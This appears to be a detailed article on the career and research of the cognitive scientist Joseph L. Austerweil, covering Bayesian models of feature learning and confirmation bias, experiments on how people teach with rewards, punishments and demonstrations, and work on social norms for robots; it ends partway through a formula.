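# Joseph L. Austerweil: career and research in cognitive science

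## Brown, Berkeley and the first models of human learning, 2003–2013

Joseph L. Austerweil is a computational cognitive scientist who builds mathematical models of how people learn, teach and remember, and tests the models against people's behavior in experiments. He is best known for his studies with Mark Ho, Michael Littman and Fiery Cushman of how people teach through demonstration, reward and punishment, and of what a human or machine learner can infer from such teaching. After a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, he held posts at Brown University and the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He has worked at the Chiba Institute of Technology since June 2025, according to the Austerweil Lab's *Joseph Austerweil moves to Chiba Tech in Japan* (2025).

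### From shuffled sentences to psychology

Austerweil began in computer science. According to *Joseph Austerweil*, a Brown University profile from the time he returned there as a professor, he arrived at Brown as an undergraduate in 2003 and worked under Eugene Charniak, a specialist in the computer processing of language. *Joseph L. Austerweil*, an entry in the academic genealogy database Neurotree, lists Charniak as his honors thesis adviser. The research problem was to have a program take a document's sentences in no particular order and arrange them so that they read coherently.

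Elsner, Austerweil and Charniak (2007), in *A Unified Local and Global Model for Discourse Coherence*, combined two kinds of clue to sentence order. Neighboring sentences tend to mention the same nouns, and documents of one type tend to cover their topics in a similar sequence. The team trained its model on 100 reports of aircraft accidents and tested it on another 100. On a scale where 1 means the original order and −1 the exact reverse, the model scored 0.50, which means it put about a quarter of all sentence pairs in the wrong order. An earlier model that used only topic sequence had scored 0.44. The reports were easy texts because they were short and formulaic, and 46 of the training reports opened with the same boilerplate preamble.

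People do this sort of thing with little apparent effort, and Austerweil told Brown University that he began to wonder, "if we're so good at it, why? How do we do it?" An answer might improve the software, and the statistics of machine learning might also describe how people do it. Thomas Griffiths, a new professor at Brown, was already working on the second idea. He gave a guest lecture on machine learning in Austerweil's introductory course on artificial intelligence. In the acknowledgments of his dissertation, *Constructing flexible feature representations using nonparametric Bayesian inference* (2012), Austerweil writes that the lecture made clear to him what he wanted to spend his life on. He took Griffiths's class and got a place in his laboratory, despite forgetting his final presentation.

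When Griffiths left for Berkeley, Austerweil followed. He took a master's degree in statistics and then, with Griffiths as adviser, a PhD in psychology (2007–2012). The other members of his committee were the machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan and the psychologists Tania Lombrozo and Stephen Palmer. From January 2013 he spent some months as a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford. Neurotree lists Noah Goodman as his mentor there. He started a project on how people form representations of events, and worked with a collaborator in England on how people with autism form representations. Brown hired him as an assistant professor the same year.

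### Two tools

Bayesian inference means revising the probability of each hypothesis by how well it predicts what one has observed. For example, a coin might be either fair or two-headed, with starting probabilities (priors) of 0.9 and 0.1. Three heads in a row have a probability (the likelihood) of 1/8 if the coin is fair and 1 if it is two-headed. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.1125 and 0.1, and rescaling these to add to one gives the revised probabilities (posteriors), 0.53 and 0.47. An ideal learner model applies this rule to a psychological problem. It sets out how a learner with stated prior knowledge should reason, and the researcher uses the result to predict what people do. On his lab's website, Austerweil says he works this way because the modeler has to make the knowledge explicit before the model can reproduce human behavior (Austerweil Lab, 2024). A good match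 is evidence about what people take for granted, but much weaker evidence about how the brain reaches the answer, since quite different procedures can produce the same result.

Reinforcement learning, which Austerweil's later work on teaching draws on, is learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. A reinforcement learning problem has states (the situations a learner can be in), actions (what it can do in each state), and rewards (positive or negative numbers that result from its actions). A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in every state. For a dog crossing a garden, the state is the spot where it stands, the actions are steps in each direction, and the reward might be 10 for reaching the door and −1 for every step in the flower bed. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted. With a discount factor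 of 0.9 per step, a reward of 10 three steps away is worth 10 × 0.9³, or about 7.3, now, so a path through the flower bed can be worth taking if it is short enough. A learner that does not know where the rewards are estimates the value of each action from experience, raising the estimate when results are better than expected and lowering it when they are worse.

### What counts as a feature

At Berkeley, Austerweil did some research on memory search but worked mainly on features, the units from which the mind builds its description of an object. Most theories of how people categorize things start with a list of features and describe how people use it, leaving open where the list comes from. Someone describing a mug would probably mention its handle and its rounded shape, but it is equally true that the mug weighs more than a sheet of paper and takes up less room than a breadbox, and nothing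 in the mug itself determines which of these facts are worth encoding. Austerweil and Griffiths (2011), in *A rational model of the effects of distributional information on feature learning*, looked for part of the explanation in how parts occur together across a set of objects. If certain parts always appear together, a learner gains nothing by treating them as separate features. If they occur independently, each part helps the learner identify the object and should be its own feature.

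Their ideal learner model works from pixels. Let X be a table with one row for each object and one column for each pixel. The learner has to find two smaller tables whose product gives back X: a table Z of ones and zeros, recording which objects have which features, and a table Y, recording what each feature looks like. Many pairs of tables will do, just as many pairs of numbers multiply to 2, so the images alone cannot settle the question and prior expectations have to help. Bayes' rule combines them:

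P(Z, Y | X) ∝ P(X | Z, Y) × P(Z) × P(Y)

The term P(X | Z, Y) is high when the features, laid on top of one another, reproduce the images well. P(Z) represents expectations about how many features there are. Fixing that number beforehand would leave half the problem unsolved, so the model uses a distribution from nonparametric Bayesian statistics, whose models have no upper limit on their complexity but are penalized for each addition to it.

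The distribution is called the Indian buffet process. Objects are treated as customers at a buffet with infinitely many dishes, and the dishes are features. The first customer takes a random number of dishes, α on average. The i-th customer takes each dish already sampled with probability m/i, where m is the number of earlier customers who took it, and then adds α/i new dishes on average. With α set to 1, the first sixteen customers take about 3.4 different dishes on average, and the next sixteen add only about 0.7 more. The number of features has no upper limit, but each extra feature makes the set of features less probable, so the model adds one only when it improves the reproduction of the images enough to make up for that.

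To test the prediction, Austerweil and Griffiths drew six parts, any three of which could be attached to a common base to make one of twenty possible shapes. In the first experiment, 28 Berkeley undergraduates each received sixteen cards and a story about a Mars rover that had found images on the wall of a cave. Half the students got a correlated set with four copies each of four shapes, so that seeing one part was a strong clue to the others. The other half got an independent set of sixteen different shapes, in which the parts combined almost freely. Each part appeared equally often in both sets. The students then rated, from 0 to 10, how likely the rover was to find various further images.

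Students with the independent set rated new combinations of the parts just as likely as shapes on their own cards (p = 0.93 for the difference), while students with the correlated set rated the familiar shapes much higher than the new combinations. The test also included shapes made by cutting the same lines into different parts. The independent group rated these well below new combinations of the parts it knew, which suggests that seeing so much variety had not led it to accept anything. The correlated group did not reliably distinguish between these two kinds of new shape, as expected if its members had learned whole shapes without picking out the parts.

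Three more experiments varied the materials. In the first, another 28 students saw cards that correlated different parts and carried different visual noise. The main contrast held, but this time the two groups did not differ in how they rated the new combinations, which the authors attributed to one test image that happened to resemble a shape in the correlated set. The second experiment, with 98 students and shaded, three-dimensional pictures of "Martian tools", clearly reproduced the earlier result. In the third, the parts were facts about fossil animals ("lays eggs", "has scaly skin"), and 28 students again distinguished more sharply between old and new combinations when the facts had been correlated. Even the independent group tended to favor the familiar animals (p = 0.10), perhaps because people who see a list of facts are inclined to count how many match.

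The paper also compares the model with other models on the first two experiments. An exemplar model judges a new image by its similarity to each stored example, and a prototype model by its similarity to their average. Principal and independent component analysis are standard statistical methods for reducing data to fewer dimensions. The figures are correlations between each model's predictions and the students' average ratings.

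| Model | Exp. 1, independent | Exp. 1, correlated | Exp. 2, independent | Exp. 2, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-learning model | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Exemplar | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Prototype | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Principal components | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Independent components | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The feature-learning model has the best overall record, but the comparison slightly favored it. The exemplar and prototype models had to work on raw pixels, and psychologists designed the exemplar model for dimensions that people perceive. Austerweil and Griffiths acknowledge this, and add that either model might do well if it started from the features their own model infers. The results do rule out pixel similarity as an explanation for the ratings. But the ratings are averages over students, so the model could fit them even if individuals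 reason in many different ways.

The 2011 model treated every pixel as independent of its neighbors, which left speckled holes in its features. A prior under which adjacent pixels tend to match filled the holes. The model also required a feature to look identical each time it appeared. Austerweil and Griffiths had already begun to relax that requirement in *Learning invariant features using the Transformed Indian Buffet Process* (2010), and found that doing so creates an ambiguity. If someone points at two vertical bars and calls them a "dax", the dax could be one rigid figure or two bars that can each move, and which of these it is determines what other objects are daxes. Austerweil gathered these extensions in the dissertation, along with a version that learns objects one at a time and so captures effects of the order in which people see them. Austerweil and Griffiths then set out the general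 scheme in *A Nonparametric Bayesian Framework for Constructing Flexible Feature Representations* (2013). All this work shares the hypothesis that the mind uses the simplest representation that fits both its prior knowledge and the context.

A much smaller experiment showed the effect of context without any modeling. The signs for addition and multiplication differ only by a rotation of 45 degrees. Austerweil showed 20 online volunteers what would normally be read as a multiplication sign, placed between two fives along a diagonal, and asked for the answer. Ten volunteers saw upright fives, and according to Brown University, seven of them read the sign as multiplication, which gives 25. The other ten saw the fives tilted along with the diagonal, and nine of them read the sign as a plus and gave 10 as the answer. The sample was very small, but if the tilt made no difference, a gap this large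 would occur only about once in fifty such experiments.

Everyone in that experiment already knew both signs. In 2017, Austerweil, Griffiths and Palmer returned to the question with images that were new to participants. According to the abstract in the Austerweil Lab's publication list, participants in two experiments learned from feedback on arithmetic problems whether an image's orientation mattered. They learned this better when they started with only weak expectations about orientation, as the researchers' ideal learner model had predicted.

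### When looking for confirmation is the right thing to do

Expectations shape both what people see and which evidence they look for. In a task Peter Wason devised in 1960, participants try to discover a rule governing sets of three numbers by proposing sets and hearing whether each one fits. The rule is that the numbers increase. Many participants settle on a narrower rule, such as increasing powers of two, and then propose sets that fit their guess, like 2-4-8, when 2-4-6 would have exposed the mistake. Psychologists have long regarded this as confirmation bias, a failure of reasoning.

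In *Seeking confirmation is rational for deterministic hypotheses* (2011), Austerweil and Griffiths proved that under certain conditions it is no failure at all. The key condition is in the title. A deterministic hypothesis makes exactly one prediction about the next event in a sequence. Suppose four hypotheses each predict a different next number, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and that the learner may ask about one number and hear yes or no. Information theory measures the expected value of the answer in bits, where one bit is the value of an answer equally likely to go either way. For a prediction with probability p, the value is

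−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Asking about the likeliest prediction yields about 0.97 bits, and asking about the other three yields 0.88, 0.72 and 0.47. The likeliest prediction yields the most because its probability is closest to one half. It would still yield the most if its probability were above one half, because the other probabilities would then sum to less than one half.

The proof also covers a second standard, which is to ask the question most likely to falsify the current favorite. This is closer to the usual advice that a good scientist should try to refute a theory. Asking about the favorite's own prediction refutes it whenever the answer is no, which happens with probability 0.6. Asking about the runner-up's prediction refutes the favorite only when the answer is yes, which happens with probability 0.3. The learner who seems to be seeking agreement is therefore more likely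 to refute the favorite.

The argument assumes that people predict the next event in a way consistent with Bayesian inference and that they test the hypothesis to which they give the highest posterior probability. In two experiments, a simple Bayesian model captured people's predictions about number sequences. In two others, the researchers changed the prior probability of particular hypotheses, and the hypotheses that people chose to test changed accordingly. These results support the assumptions, but they do not show that people calculate information in bits, since a habit of testing one's best guess would produce the same choices. The proof concerns only which question to ask, so it does not justify forms of confirmation bias that involve how people treat evidence they already have, such as explaining away evidence against a favored theory.

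How much a test reveals depends on which prediction is tested. If the four hypotheses are "even numbers", "multiples of four", "powers of two" and "numbers above four", all of them allow 8. Asking about 8 is therefore certain to get a yes and provides no information, however probable the favored hypothesis is. The same problem arises in Wason's task. Every set of increasing powers of two is also a set of increasing numbers, so someone who tests only what the narrower guess predicts will always get a yes.

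In *Confirmation bias is rational when hypotheses are sparse*, Perfors and Navarro (2009) started from an earlier version of the proof, which Austerweil and Griffiths had presented in 2008, and loosened its condition from "one prediction" to "few". A hypothesis is sparse if it holds for only a small share of the possible cases, as "divisible by 12" does among the numbers up to 1,000. The best yes-or-no question is one whose answer would be yes under half of the remaining hypotheses. When most hypotheses are sparse and the learner has only a few of them in mind, a question picked at random will nearly always get a no. Learners can correct for this by favoring questions whose answer would be yes if one of their own hypotheses were true. Perfors and Navarro simulated a game with 128 possible rules, each true of about a fifth of the cases, and a player who could consider seven rules at a time.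 Asking questions that the player expected to get a yes eliminated wrong rules faster than asking questions expected to get a no. A player able to hold all 128 rules in mind would not need the bias, and could find the right one in exactly seven questions by eliminating half of the remaining rules each time.

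## Rewards, punishments and social norms: the work begun at Brown, 2013–2021

After returning to Brown in 2013, Austerweil began to study learners who have a teacher, and what the teacher expects of them. The learners in his Berkeley models had worked alone, on evidence they came across or asked for. He continued this research on teaching at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, where he was working by 2017.

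Mark Ho, a graduate student in Austerweil's department, was first author of the main papers. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown, brought expertise in reinforcement learning, and Fiery Cushman, a psychologist at Harvard, a background in moral psychology. *Teaching Agents with Evaluative Feedback*, Ho's master's project, advised by Littman, starts with a four-year-old who builds dirt castles and tracks mud across the living room carpet. Explaining that mud is bad will probably not be enough, so her parents will also need some mix of reward and punishment. The group wanted to know how people expect such a mix to work.

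### Feedback as reinforcement and as communication

Evaluative feedback is praise, reward, criticism or punishment given in response to a learner's action. Suppose parents give a two-year-old candy for using the toilet. Under the reinforcement hypothesis, teachers assume that the learner is trying to collect rewards, so the parents would expect him to conclude that using the toilet is a good way to get candy. Under the communication hypothesis, teachers assume that the learner treats feedback as a signal of which action is correct, so the parents would expect him to conclude that using the toilet is the right thing to do.

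The reinforcement hypothesis has a long history. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) compares the place of reward and punishment in psychological theory to that of gravity in physics. The hypothesis is also hard to test, because both hypotheses predict the same feedback for a single action, such as pressing a lever. Their predictions differ when the learner has to carry out a sequence of actions.

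Suppose a trainer wants a dog to walk along a path and through a door, and gives it +2 for each step forward and −1 for each step back. A step back followed by a step forward earns the dog one point, and it can repeat this for ever. A dog that maximizes reward values an action by adding up all the feedback that will follow if it acts as profitably as possible from then on:

Q(s, a) = f₀ + γf₁ + γ²f₂ + …

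Here f₀ is the feedback for taking action a in state s, f₁ and f₂ are the feedback for the next two actions, and γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.9 and the dog is one step from the door, going in earns 2 and ends the session. Stepping back, then forward, then going in earns −1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 2, or 2.42, so the detour is better. Another detour raises the total for the same reason, and pacing back and forth forever is worth about 4.2. The dog goes in only if its discount factor is below about 0.82, because it then values later rewards too little to make the detour worthwhile.

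A dog that treats feedback as a signal does a different calculation. It tries to infer the target policy π*, meaning the whole set of actions that the trainer considers right, from the history h of what it did and what feedback it got:

P(π* | h) ∝ P(h | π*) × P(π*)

Suppose the dog first thinks that forward and back are equally likely to be right, and expects the trainer to praise right actions and scold wrong ones nine times out of ten. Praise for one step forward raises its estimate of the probability that forward is right from 0.5 to 0.9, and praise for a second raises it to 0.99. Further praise gives the dog almost no new information, so it has no reason to turn around, and it walks to the door.

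Computer scientists call a loop that yields a net reward a positive reward cycle. A trainer who expects the dog to maximize reward should avoid creating one, either by rewarding only the arrival at the door or by penalizing each step back at least as much as a step forward is rewarded. A trainer who expects the dog to read signals need not avoid such cycles. The group could therefore test the hypotheses by looking for them in people's feedback.

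### Training virtual dogs and children

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) used an online task in which a dog had to reach a house on a three-by-three grid of tiles. The correct path went up two tiles from the bottom left corner and then right two tiles to the house, avoiding the other four tiles, which were garden. In the first experiment, 39 people watched 24 different dogs make one move each, covering every possible move on the grid. After each move, they responded on a slider that ran from a mild shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1).

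A dog could take three steps along the path and then return to the start through the garden. People's feedback for that loop added up to +1.20 on average, and 36 of the 39 gave it a positive total. The loop would matter only if people thought dogs consider the future, so the researchers also asked about that. Thirty-five participants judged that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing.

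In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) reanalyzed these data and added five new experiments. They calculated how a learner maximizing long-term reward (γ = 0.99) would respond to each person's feedback, and found that for 38 of the 39 participants it would keep repeating a loop of actions.

Not everyone gave feedback as the communication hypothesis predicts, though. Fifteen people rewarded right moves and punished wrong ones. Another sixteen rewarded the dog for being on the path whichever way it was walking, and the remaining eight fell into several smaller groups. Neither hypothesis had predicted the second pattern, which creates an even easier loop because the dog can earn praise by pacing back and forth on the path. Ho and colleagues suggest that these people may have been teaching "stay on the path" before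 teaching the rest, or may have expected the dog to generalize from one path tile to another. Eleven of the sixteen had mentioned the house when describing the task beforehand, so most had not simply misunderstood it.

A shock is a standard reinforcement and a scolding is a standard message, so a scale containing both might have made the result hard to interpret. In one of the new experiments, 40 people used a purely physical scale (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and another 40 used a purely verbal one. In the physical group, 36 people gave feedback containing at least one positive cycle, as did 35 in the verbal group.

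To test whether cycles disappear once the dog has learned the task, the researchers had people train a single dog that improved on a fixed schedule, whatever feedback it got. In the 2015 paper, 37 people trained it for eight days. It performed perfectly on the sixth and seventh days, then walked the loop through the garden on the eighth. The loop still earned +0.67 on average, but the number of people who gave it a positive total fell to 24. In the 2019 follow-up, 41 people saw seven perfect days before the loop, and its average value fell to +0.19, which is not reliably different from zero. This is the weakest part of the case against reinforcement, because people do seem to phase rewards out. But correct steps along the way still earned clearly positive feedback, so shorter loops, which the experiment did not test, could still earn a positive total.

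The last three experiments, each with 180 people, replaced the scripted dog with learning algorithms. Four of the six algorithms maximized reward, two by trial and error and two by planning with a map of the grid. The other two inferred the target policy from feedback. Training lasted ten days, with at most ten steps per day. In one experiment the dogs sometimes moved at random, and in another they never did. In the third, the learner was a muddy four-year-old called Alex, who had to reach the bathroom along the wooden floor without crossing the white carpet.

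People taught every kind of learner to stay on the path. They had much more success getting the signal-reading learners to finish the task, while reward-maximizers tended to stay on the path collecting praise. All six algorithms learned the task from simulated teachers that gave a large reward at the goal and punished stepping backward or onto garden tiles. Human teachers who could see a learner exploiting their rewards did not reduce those rewards more than other teachers did, and in the first of the three experiments they gave the planning algorithms slightly larger rewards than the trial-and-error ones. In general, people had more trouble training algorithms that were better at maximizing reward.

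These results are strong evidence that people do not design their feedback as incentives for a patient reward-maximizer. The evidence that they intend it as communication is less direct. Someone who meant to provide incentives but failed to foresee the loop would give the same feedback, and Ho and colleagues note that even people who understand reinforcement learning often create such cycles by mistake. People watched the problem for days without fixing it, which makes a simple oversight less likely but still possible. The question about scoldings and praises does not settle the matter either, because a person can believe that a dog would like a certain bundle of feedback without believing that it would plan six steps ahead to get it.

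The two hypotheses also overlap. According to the 2019 paper, praise and punishment would be odd signals if they were not already pleasant and unpleasant, because a shock could then just as well mean "correct". All the learners were virtual, so the experiments show what teachers expect, leaving open whether real dogs and children learn that way. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, a study without Austerweil, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) examined the recipient's side. They found that people infer the intention behind a punishment, and expect a harmless punishment that carries a message to work as well as a harmful one.

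Another open question is what happens when both parties can teach and learn. Most research on repeated games assumes that players treat payoffs only as incentives. Ho and colleagues propose instead studying games whose moves unfold over time. Ho, Littman and Austerweil had already studied such games in 2016 with Max Kleiman-Weiner and Joshua Tenenbaum.

### What this means for machines

Ho and colleagues think their results matter for machines that learn from human feedback, although they did not test how people teach a learner presented as a robot or an AI system. Programmers can prevent cycles by making a machine consider only immediate reward, but it then no longer generalizes usefully to later actions. Alternatively, the machine can interpret feedback as a signal. Littman had helped to develop this approach before the experiments with dogs. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) introduced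 two algorithms that treat feedback as communication whose meaning depends on both the behavior the trainer wants and the trainer's teaching strategy. Some trainers, for instance, use silence to convey something. Ho and colleagues (2019) cite this line of work as evidence that people find machines easier to teach when they interpret feedback as a signal, and call it a promising direction because it matches how people already teach. At Wisconsin, Austerweil again studied what people assume about machine learners in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (2020), written with the computer scientist Xiaojin Zhu and others.

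A teacher can also intervene physically, by picking up the dog and moving it. In *Teaching by Intervention* (2017), Ho, Littman and Austerweil compared three ways of doing this. Undoing returns the learner to where it made the mistake. Correcting puts it where the right move would have taken it. Backward chaining starts the learner near the goal and moves the starting point farther away as it improves. In simulations with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, undoing worked best if the teacher caught nearly every mistake, because wrong moves then left the learner where it was. Correcting worked less well because it moved the learner forward even though it hadn't made the right move. When the teacher rarely intervened, backward chaining worked better.

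The researchers then asked 35 people to train a virtual dog to go to its own bowl and avoid the neighbor's bowl and two lawns. People intervened after 66% of wrong moves and 6% of right ones. On average, 59% of a person's interventions undid the dog's move and 15% corrected it. At that rate of intervention, backward chaining would have worked about as well for the algorithm, yet people seldom used it. One possible reason, which Ho and colleagues raise, is that the pupil people have in mind does not learn like a standard reinforcement learner.

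### Norms for people and robots

Many of the rules that parents and dog owners teach are shared by a whole community. Austerweil studied such rules with Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown, and Matthias Scheutz, who directs the Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory at Tufts University. Scheutz was leading a project on moral competence in robots, and Malle was one of its co-leaders. Malle told Stacey (2014) that such competence includes knowing the norms of one's community and being able to follow them. According to his University of Wisconsin–Madison profile, Austerweil also received a grant from DARPA, the US military's research agency, to study human-machine collaboration in terms of networks of norms.

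Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015), in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, argued that a robot meant as a collaborator or social partner must be able to learn, represent, activate and apply norms. They looked to people for a model, and proposed that the human norm system has four properties:

- **Flexible learning:** people can learn very different norms, even though all norms share a general logical format.
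- **Structured representations:** the mind stores norms in an organized way.
- **Context-sensitive activation:** a situation brings to mind the norms that apply to it.
- **Continuous updating:** people keep revising the norms they have learned.

Malle, Bello and Scheutz added some detail in a later paper without Austerweil, *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (2019). They define a norm as an instruction to perform or not perform an action in a certain context, provided that enough people in the community follow it and demand that others follow it. Standing in line to order coffee is a norm, but putting milk in the coffee is only a common preference, because nobody demands it of anyone else. They also describe two ways in which a context could activate norms. A robot could first recognize that it is in a library and then retrieve the norms for libraries. Or individual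 features, such as a chair or a person giving a speech, could each activate their own norms without the robot having to identify the kind of place it is in.

In *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations* (2021), Malle, Austerweil and colleagues measured how readily contexts activate norms in people. In their first study, 119 people saw pictures of everyday scenes, such as a library, a beach and a restaurant, and had up to a minute per scene to type norms. Some listed what they were supposed to do there (prescriptions), some what they were not allowed to do (prohibitions), and some what they were allowed to do (permissions). In the second study, 350 people saw the same scenes and judged possible actions one at a time, answering questions such as "Are you supposed to do this here?" Half the actions were ones that people in the first study had often listed for that scene, and the rest came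 from the lists for other scenes.

| Measure | Prescriptions | Prohibitions |
|---|---|---|
| Norms listed per scene | 6.37 | 4.95 |
| Average agreement on the ten most common norms | 37% | 27% |
| Share of those norms unique to one scene | 87.5% | 48.8% |
| "Yes" to norms from the same scene | 95% | 83% |
| "Yes" to norms from other scenes | 51% | 68% |
| Time to say "yes", same scene | 1.09 s | 1.52 s |
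| Time to say "yes", other scenes | 1.33 s | 1.37 s |

The results for permissions were similar to those for prescriptions. People accepted a prescription about a quarter of a second faster when it belonged to the scene in front of them, which suggests that the picture had already brought it to mind. They responded more slowly to prohibitions that matched the scene than to those that didn't. The researchers could not explain this reversal, and it did not reappear in a replication then under way.

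Malle and colleagues think the difference reflects the separate purposes of prescriptions and prohibitions. People need to know what to do when they enter a place, so it helps if prescriptions come to mind at once. A prohibition is useful only when someone is considering the forbidden action. For example, some beaches need a rule against nudity because others permit it, but they don't need a rule against murder.

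The wording of the questions could have caused some of the difference, because "not allowed" contains a negation and takes longer to process. People answered about a tenth of a second faster when asked about "forbidden" actions, but still much more slowly than for prescriptions. Another possible explanation, that prohibitions apply in more places, is harder to rule out. The researchers calculated how well people told a scene's own norms from norms borrowed from other scenes, and found that they did much worse with prohibitions. But that calculation counts every "yes" to a borrowed norm as an error, even when the norm did apply. All eight scenes were ordinary public places, and the paper acknowledges that dangerous places might bring more prohibitions to mind.

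The finding fits a design that Malle, Bello and Scheutz had proposed for robots in 2019. A robot that checked every action it considered against every prohibition it knew would soon have too much to compute. They suggested that a robot instead plan mainly from the prescriptions for its current context, which are few enough to handle, and ask a person when a goal is not among them.

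## Showing and doing: how people teach by demonstration, 2016–2021

Austerweil joined the psychology department at the University of Wisconsin–Madison as an assistant professor in the summer of 2016. According to his university profile, he won the William K. Estes Young Investigator Award in mathematical psychology in 2019 and became an associate professor in 2021. He kept working with Ho, Littman and Cushman after the move. The group studied teaching by demonstration, in which the teacher performs the task and the learner watches, as well as teaching by feedback.

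*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) begins with the example of someone cooking a chicken. A cook who just wants dinner works as efficiently as possible, but one being watched by a complete beginner might make a point of visibly washing their hands after touching the raw meat, to signal that it should not touch other food. The hand washing is a communicative demonstration, an action performed partly so that an observer will learn from it.

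### A model of doing, observing and showing

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring what someone is trying to achieve from how they act, by finding rewards that would explain their behavior. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the rewards are given and the learner looks for good behavior. The inverse method is useful because engineers often find it hard to write down the right objective for a machine, and rewards carry over to new situations. A robot that only copied a cook's movements would fail in a different kitchen, but one that had inferred that the cook was trying to avoid contamination could keep raw meat away from the salad there too.

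Standard versions of the method assume that the person is simply doing the task, as well as they can apart from some random errors. The 2016 paper builds on that assumption in three steps. A doer in state s, who knows the reward function R, chooses action a with probability

P_doing(a | s, R) ∝ exp(Q*(s, a) / λ)

Here Q* is the total reward the doer can expect after that action if all later actions are the best available. The number λ sets how random the doer is. When λ is close to zero, the doer always takes the best action, and when it is very large, the doer chooses at random. The probability of a whole path j is the product of the probabilities of its actions.

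The observer sees the path and uses Bayesian inference to work out the rewards:

P_observing(R | j) ∝ P_doing(j | R) × P(R)

Someone who is showing the task anticipates this inference, and favors paths that lead the observer to the true reward function:

P_showing(j | R) ∝ P_observing(R | j)^α

The larger α is, the more strongly the teacher prefers the most informative path. This last step comes from a theory of teaching by example that Patrick Shafto, Noah Goodman and Thomas Griffiths published in 2014. To teach the concept "even numbers", a teacher could give the examples 2, 2, 2 or the examples 2, 18, 202. Random draws would produce the two sets equally often, but a learner who saw the repeated 2 would probably conclude that the concept was "the number 2".

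Suppose that two equally short routes lead to a goal and that one of them crosses orange tiles. If orange is safe, a doer takes either route half the time. If orange is costly, the doer avoids it 95% of the time. An observer who starts with even odds and sees someone cross the orange tiles calculates

P(safe | orange route) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 0.91

Seeing the other route gives 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.95), or about 0.34. A teacher who knows that orange is safe should therefore cross it. In the model, the teacher does so about 73% of the time when α is 1 and about 87% when α is 2, compared with 50% for a doer.

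The model also predicts that teachers will loop back over informative tiles when the penalty for extra steps is small, since every crossing adds evidence. One weakness is that the formula for showing leaves out the teacher's own penalties, which affect the prediction only through what the observer expects of someone simply doing the task. With α at 1, a teacher who knows that orange carries a penalty would cross it 12% of the time, more often than someone with nothing to teach.

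### Two experiments on small grids

In the first experiment, 59 online participants moved around a grid with three possible goals and were told where the reward was in each of nine rounds. The "Do" group earned a bonus for reaching it. In the "Show" group, the bonus depended on how well a partner did on the task after seeing the participant's moves, without knowing the reward's location. People could reach one goal by going right and then up, or up and then right. Going right first was also a sensible way to start toward another goal, so going up first showed more clearly which goal they were heading for.

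For the two goals where the model predicted a difference, people in the Show group took the clearer approach in an average of 1.82 of three rounds, compared with 1.05 in the Do group (p < 0.001), even though reaching the goal would have revealed its location anyway. The model predicted no difference for the third goal, but the Show group took paths with several turns in more rounds (0.83 on average, compared with 0.26). Ho and colleagues suggest that these people were trying to signal a straight diagonal path to the goal on a grid that allowed only horizontal and vertical steps.

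In the second experiment, people had something to teach that a learner could use on a different grid. White tiles were safe, and a yellow tile ended the round with a reward of 10 points. Orange, purple and cyan could each be safe or dangerous, and each step on a dangerous color lost two points. This made eight possible reward functions. After practice with all eight, 58 participants played one round of each, knowing which colors were safe. All of them played for points, but half also learned that another person would watch their moves and then play on a different grid, and that this person's points would be added to the participant's bonus.

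People in the Do group mostly took efficient routes. Those in the Show group visited a wider variety of safe colors and stayed on colored tiles when they could have used white ones. After reaching their first colored tile, they made 87% of their moves on color, compared with 82% in the Do group. The biggest difference was in looping: the Show group returned to places they had already visited 1.38 times on average, against 0.10 times in the Do group. The two groups won about the same number of points, because extra steps on safe tiles lost no points. The experiment therefore shows that people will take extra steps to teach, but gives little evidence of how much they would give up to do it.

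Ho and colleagues then ran maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning, at the time a leading algorithm for inferring rewards, on the paths. The algorithm assumes that each path comes from someone doing the task rather than teaching it. It estimates a reward for each color on a continuous scale, without the information that there are only two possibilities. It still recovered the true rewards better from showing than from doing, both with people's paths and with paths generated by the models.

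NIPS, the conference now called NeurIPS, has published the reviews of the submitted draft of *Showing versus doing* (2016). One of the six reviewers doubted that a proper analysis of variance would find any effect in the first experiment, and suspected that the Show group in the second had just behaved more randomly. The final paper includes that analysis, which does find an effect. It also reports that the model of showing fits the Show group better than the model of doing, even when the doing model's randomness is fitted to the data. Another reviewer could not see how the predictions followed from the equations, and the authors added a proof for a simpler case.

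Other criticisms still apply to the published version. A reviewer objected that the figure for the first experiment shows only each model's two most likely paths, which hides how well the models rank the rest. The final figure has the same limitation. Another question in the reviews was whether clearer paths had helped anyone learn, and in 2016 the only learner tested was the algorithm.

### Observers who know about the teaching

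Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018) then tested human learners in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*. They showed the 464 paths from the colored grid to new participants, who each watched one path and judged which colors were safe. Some of these observers were told that their partner knew they were watching and was trying to show them the safe and dangerous colors. The rest were not told this. Both groups saw both kinds of path, so some observers who had been told their partner was teaching them watched the moves of someone who had only been playing for points.

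Paths from the Show group multiplied the odds of a correct judgment by about 1.5. Telling observers about the teaching multiplied the odds by a further 1.14, an effect that was barely statistically significant (p < 0.05). Most of the benefit therefore came from what the teacher did. Telling observers about the teaching seemed to help about equally for both kinds of path, so the experiment gives no sign that looking for a lesson that wasn't there did much harm.

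The 2018 paper also changed the model. A teacher now plans one step at a time, and each step earns

R(s, a, s′) + κ × (b′ − b)

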